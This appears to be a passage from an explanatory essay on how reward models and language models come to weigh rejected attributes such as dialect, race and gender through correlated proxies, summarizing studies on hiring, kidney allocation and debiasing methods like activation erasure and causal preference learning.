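They tested this with answers that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated raters who weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and following instructions at 3/4, then trained reward models on sets of answers in which the two features correlated to different degrees.

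| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new answers with the same correlation | Accuracy when the correlation was negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on answers like those in training would hardly notice a problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full data set. People want both of these features, but a reward model could just as easily confuse a feature they want with one they reject.

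### Clarity and dialect

Suppose a company tells raters to reward clear, professional answers, and everyone agrees that race, class and nationality should not count. If nearly all the answers that raters consider professional are in the standard English of educated Americans, the reward model may learn to reward that dialect, and professionalism, a factor people accept, would then stand in for attributes they reject.

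Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English. They translated 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. After translation, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that gave out a PIN higher in the translated version.

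All 17 models also gave the mainstream version of an answer a higher score on average, with medium to large effects in most cases. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English, so a language model trained on these scores would learn to answer in a different dialect from the user's.

The evidence is weaker for text that people wrote themselves. On 2,365 such pairs, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets are unlike the answers reward models usually score. But reviewers gave one set of the automatic translation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty found with translated text may be for stilted writing.

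In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found a less consistent bias in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem worded in standard English and in African American English. Eight showed a significant difference between the dialects, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the type of problem. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English.

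Neither study traced the bias to what raters were told. Mire and colleagues suggest it comes partly from a shortage of African American English in the training data. Raters' own attitudes and the text the network was trained on before the ratings could also contribute, but nobody has measured how much each matters.

### Hiring decisions

More research exists on hiring, where language models already screen applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real resumes with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, along with instructions not to discriminate. In simple tests, the instructions nearly eliminated differences in interview rates. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favor of Black and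 female candidates.

They then removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Most employers accept education as a factor, and colleges differ in more than the race of their students. But the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed what the models had learned about race from names, which suggests race was part of the reason.

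In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteer work to 100 otherwise neutral resumes without names. The 18 models they tested tended to rank Chinese and white men highest and Malay and Indian women lowest. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, and hobbies and activities revealed gender. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that belonging to a robotics club might be evidence of a candidate's skills. But when they tested four models on resumes that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that required no particular language, all four chose the resume associated with Chinese candidates most often.

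Newer models seem to react less to names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.12 points. The later models either favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or, like GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models gave identical candidates equal ranks and usually recognized an obvious fairness test, so the researchers also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. Being listed first had an effect about as large as, or larger than,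 any demographic effect they measured.

These results are reassuring about names, but people rarely endorse names as a factor. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their findings may not apply to dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test of 14.8 million prompts where different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A model that ignores names may still respond to colleges or languages.

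Training on human norms may itself increase the influence of attributes people reject. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after this training, using invented candidates for 177 occupations. The training increased the weights the models gave to qualifications by 235 to 352 percent. But it also increased the advantage for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. The comparison covers all of this later training, so it can't show how much of the change came from a reward model.

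### How language models choose between kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same 28 comparisons that 289 people had judged for Freedman and colleagues. The models agreed with people about the best and worst patients but often weighed the factors differently. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the reverse.

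Some models based their choices on a single factor. Two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favored the one who rarely drank. People made tradeoffs and could choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. These are 2024 and 2025 models, so current ones may behave differently.

The profiles didn't mention race, so the study is not direct evidence about stand-ins. But relying on one accepted factor can widen a gap between groups even if the model gives group membership no weight. Ranking the kidney patients by life expectancy alone gives 69 of the 100 kidneys to patients with A = 0. Those patients get 64 if the ranking gives 0.20 points for each year of waiting and 0.10 for each expected year of life, and waiting time has a standard deviation of 2 years in both groups.

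### Telling the model to ignore an attribute

The closest equivalent of a blind model is a language model that reads text without names and is told to ignore race. Tan and colleagues' resumes show the limits of removing names, and Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts show the limits of the instructions. *Reward Model Perspectives*, an earlier study by Yang (2025), likewise concludes that prompting a reward model to reflect a particular group's views isn't enough to overcome its biases.

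A language model has no list of inputs for an auditor to check, and its explanations are a poor substitute. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its written reasoning. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for a short explanation didn't reliably make decisions fairer, and the gaps between groups grew slightly on average.

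An instruction to ignore race also comes too late to remove any extra weight that a factor such as life expectancy gained in training.

### Erasing the attribute inside the network

While a network reads a text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black candidates and for texts about white candidates. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

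v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. If those averages are 1 and 3, every text gets a value of 2. The researchers did the same for gender.

In four open models, this usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when college signaled race, even though the direction came from texts that didn't use college that way. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

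This method may work more like the third view, although it looks like the second, which removes every trace of an attribute. Residualizing changes a patient's life expectancy figure, whereas this method changes only what the network has inferred about the patient's group. If the network stores life expectancy and group separately, and learned the right weight for life expectancy, the kidney patients' gap would be 0.40. If it stores them together, erasing group would also remove some of the information about life expectancy. The experiments can't distinguish these cases because the resumes they compared had the same qualifications.

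Erasing one direction may also leave other traces of the attribute. Training for equal average scores carries a different risk, because image classifiers trained for parity often reached it by detecting the attribute. A language model could likewise equalize scores by detecting dialect, which Yang identified from the activations of nine models with at least 99 percent accuracy.

### Modeling the attribute and holding it fixed

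Pope and Sydnor's procedure would fit a reward model with the attribute included and then give every answer the same value for it. Let D be 1 for an answer in African American English and 0 otherwise, and suppose raters take half a point off for the dialect. The developer would fit

score = r(x, y) − 0.50D

and use only r(x, y) afterward. But r comes from a network that can recognize the dialect from the text. It could learn the penalty itself and leave D with a weight of zero, in which case dropping D would change nothing.

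A developer could avoid this by showing raters the same answer in both dialects. If raters pick the mainstream version 62 percent of the time, the penalty is about half a point. The developer could then fix the weight on D at −0.50 while training the rest of the model, so that r doesn't have to account for the penalty. No published work seems to have tested this method on dialect, race or class in a reward model.

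### Causal preference learning

Some raters may choose the mainstream version because they find it easier to follow, and others because they look down on the dialect. On the fourth view, a developer might keep the influence of the first reason and block that of the second. To do this, the developer needs to know why raters chose as they did. Causal preference learning tries to predict how their choices would change if one feature of an answer changed.

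Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the approach on raters with two different goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two groups tended to write different kinds of prompts, so a model could mistake the type of prompt for something the rater valued. When goal and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three of their models were less than 55 percent accurate on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing.

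Adding mismatched cases to the training data helped every model. A model that processed the text the same way for every goal but scored each goal separately did better than one that took the goal as an extra input. It improved further when a competing network penalized it for revealing the rater's goal.

This is evidence that causal methods can reduce confusion between correlated features, but the experiment didn't involve demographic attributes or separate acceptable routes from unacceptable ones. The methods also need data in which the features don't always occur together. If raters never see a professional answer in African American English, we can't tell from their choices whether they are responding to professionalism or to dialect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore favor collecting better data, by deliberately varying features, over relying on changes to the network.

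### Asking raters and users

Developers could show raters how the reward model treats each dialect and ask whether they still want the same standard of professionalism. No study discussed here has tested this. In the closest one, *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of often offensive comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other.

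The answers depended partly on who was asked. People whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting different treatment than college graduates did. Models trained on different groups' answers also behaved differently. An equally weighted combination of models trained on separate groups predicted the answers of people in overlapping groups better than one model trained on everyone's answers. A company that asks its raters to settle the conflict therefore has to decide whose answers count, and the raters may not resemble the people who will use the model.

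Users may also want something the designer doesn't expect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A designer who rewards replies in the dialect, believing a model should answer people in their own, may therefore give these speakers a chatbot they trust less.

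Leaving the decision to the user works only if the user can see the conflict. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened resumes with a simulated AI that favored some races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. A doctor who sees only the recommended patient may also follow the recommendation, so the model should also show which patient it would recommend under the other reading.

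Language models have rarely indicated on their own that a choice is difficult. When Dickerson and colleagues let them either choose between kidney patients or flip a coin, the models flipped a coin far less often than people did. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. This made the models better at predicting people's choices, and they began to flip coins when that was an option. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model that made the same mistakes about conflicting instructions would often ask people needless questions and fail to ask when it needed to.
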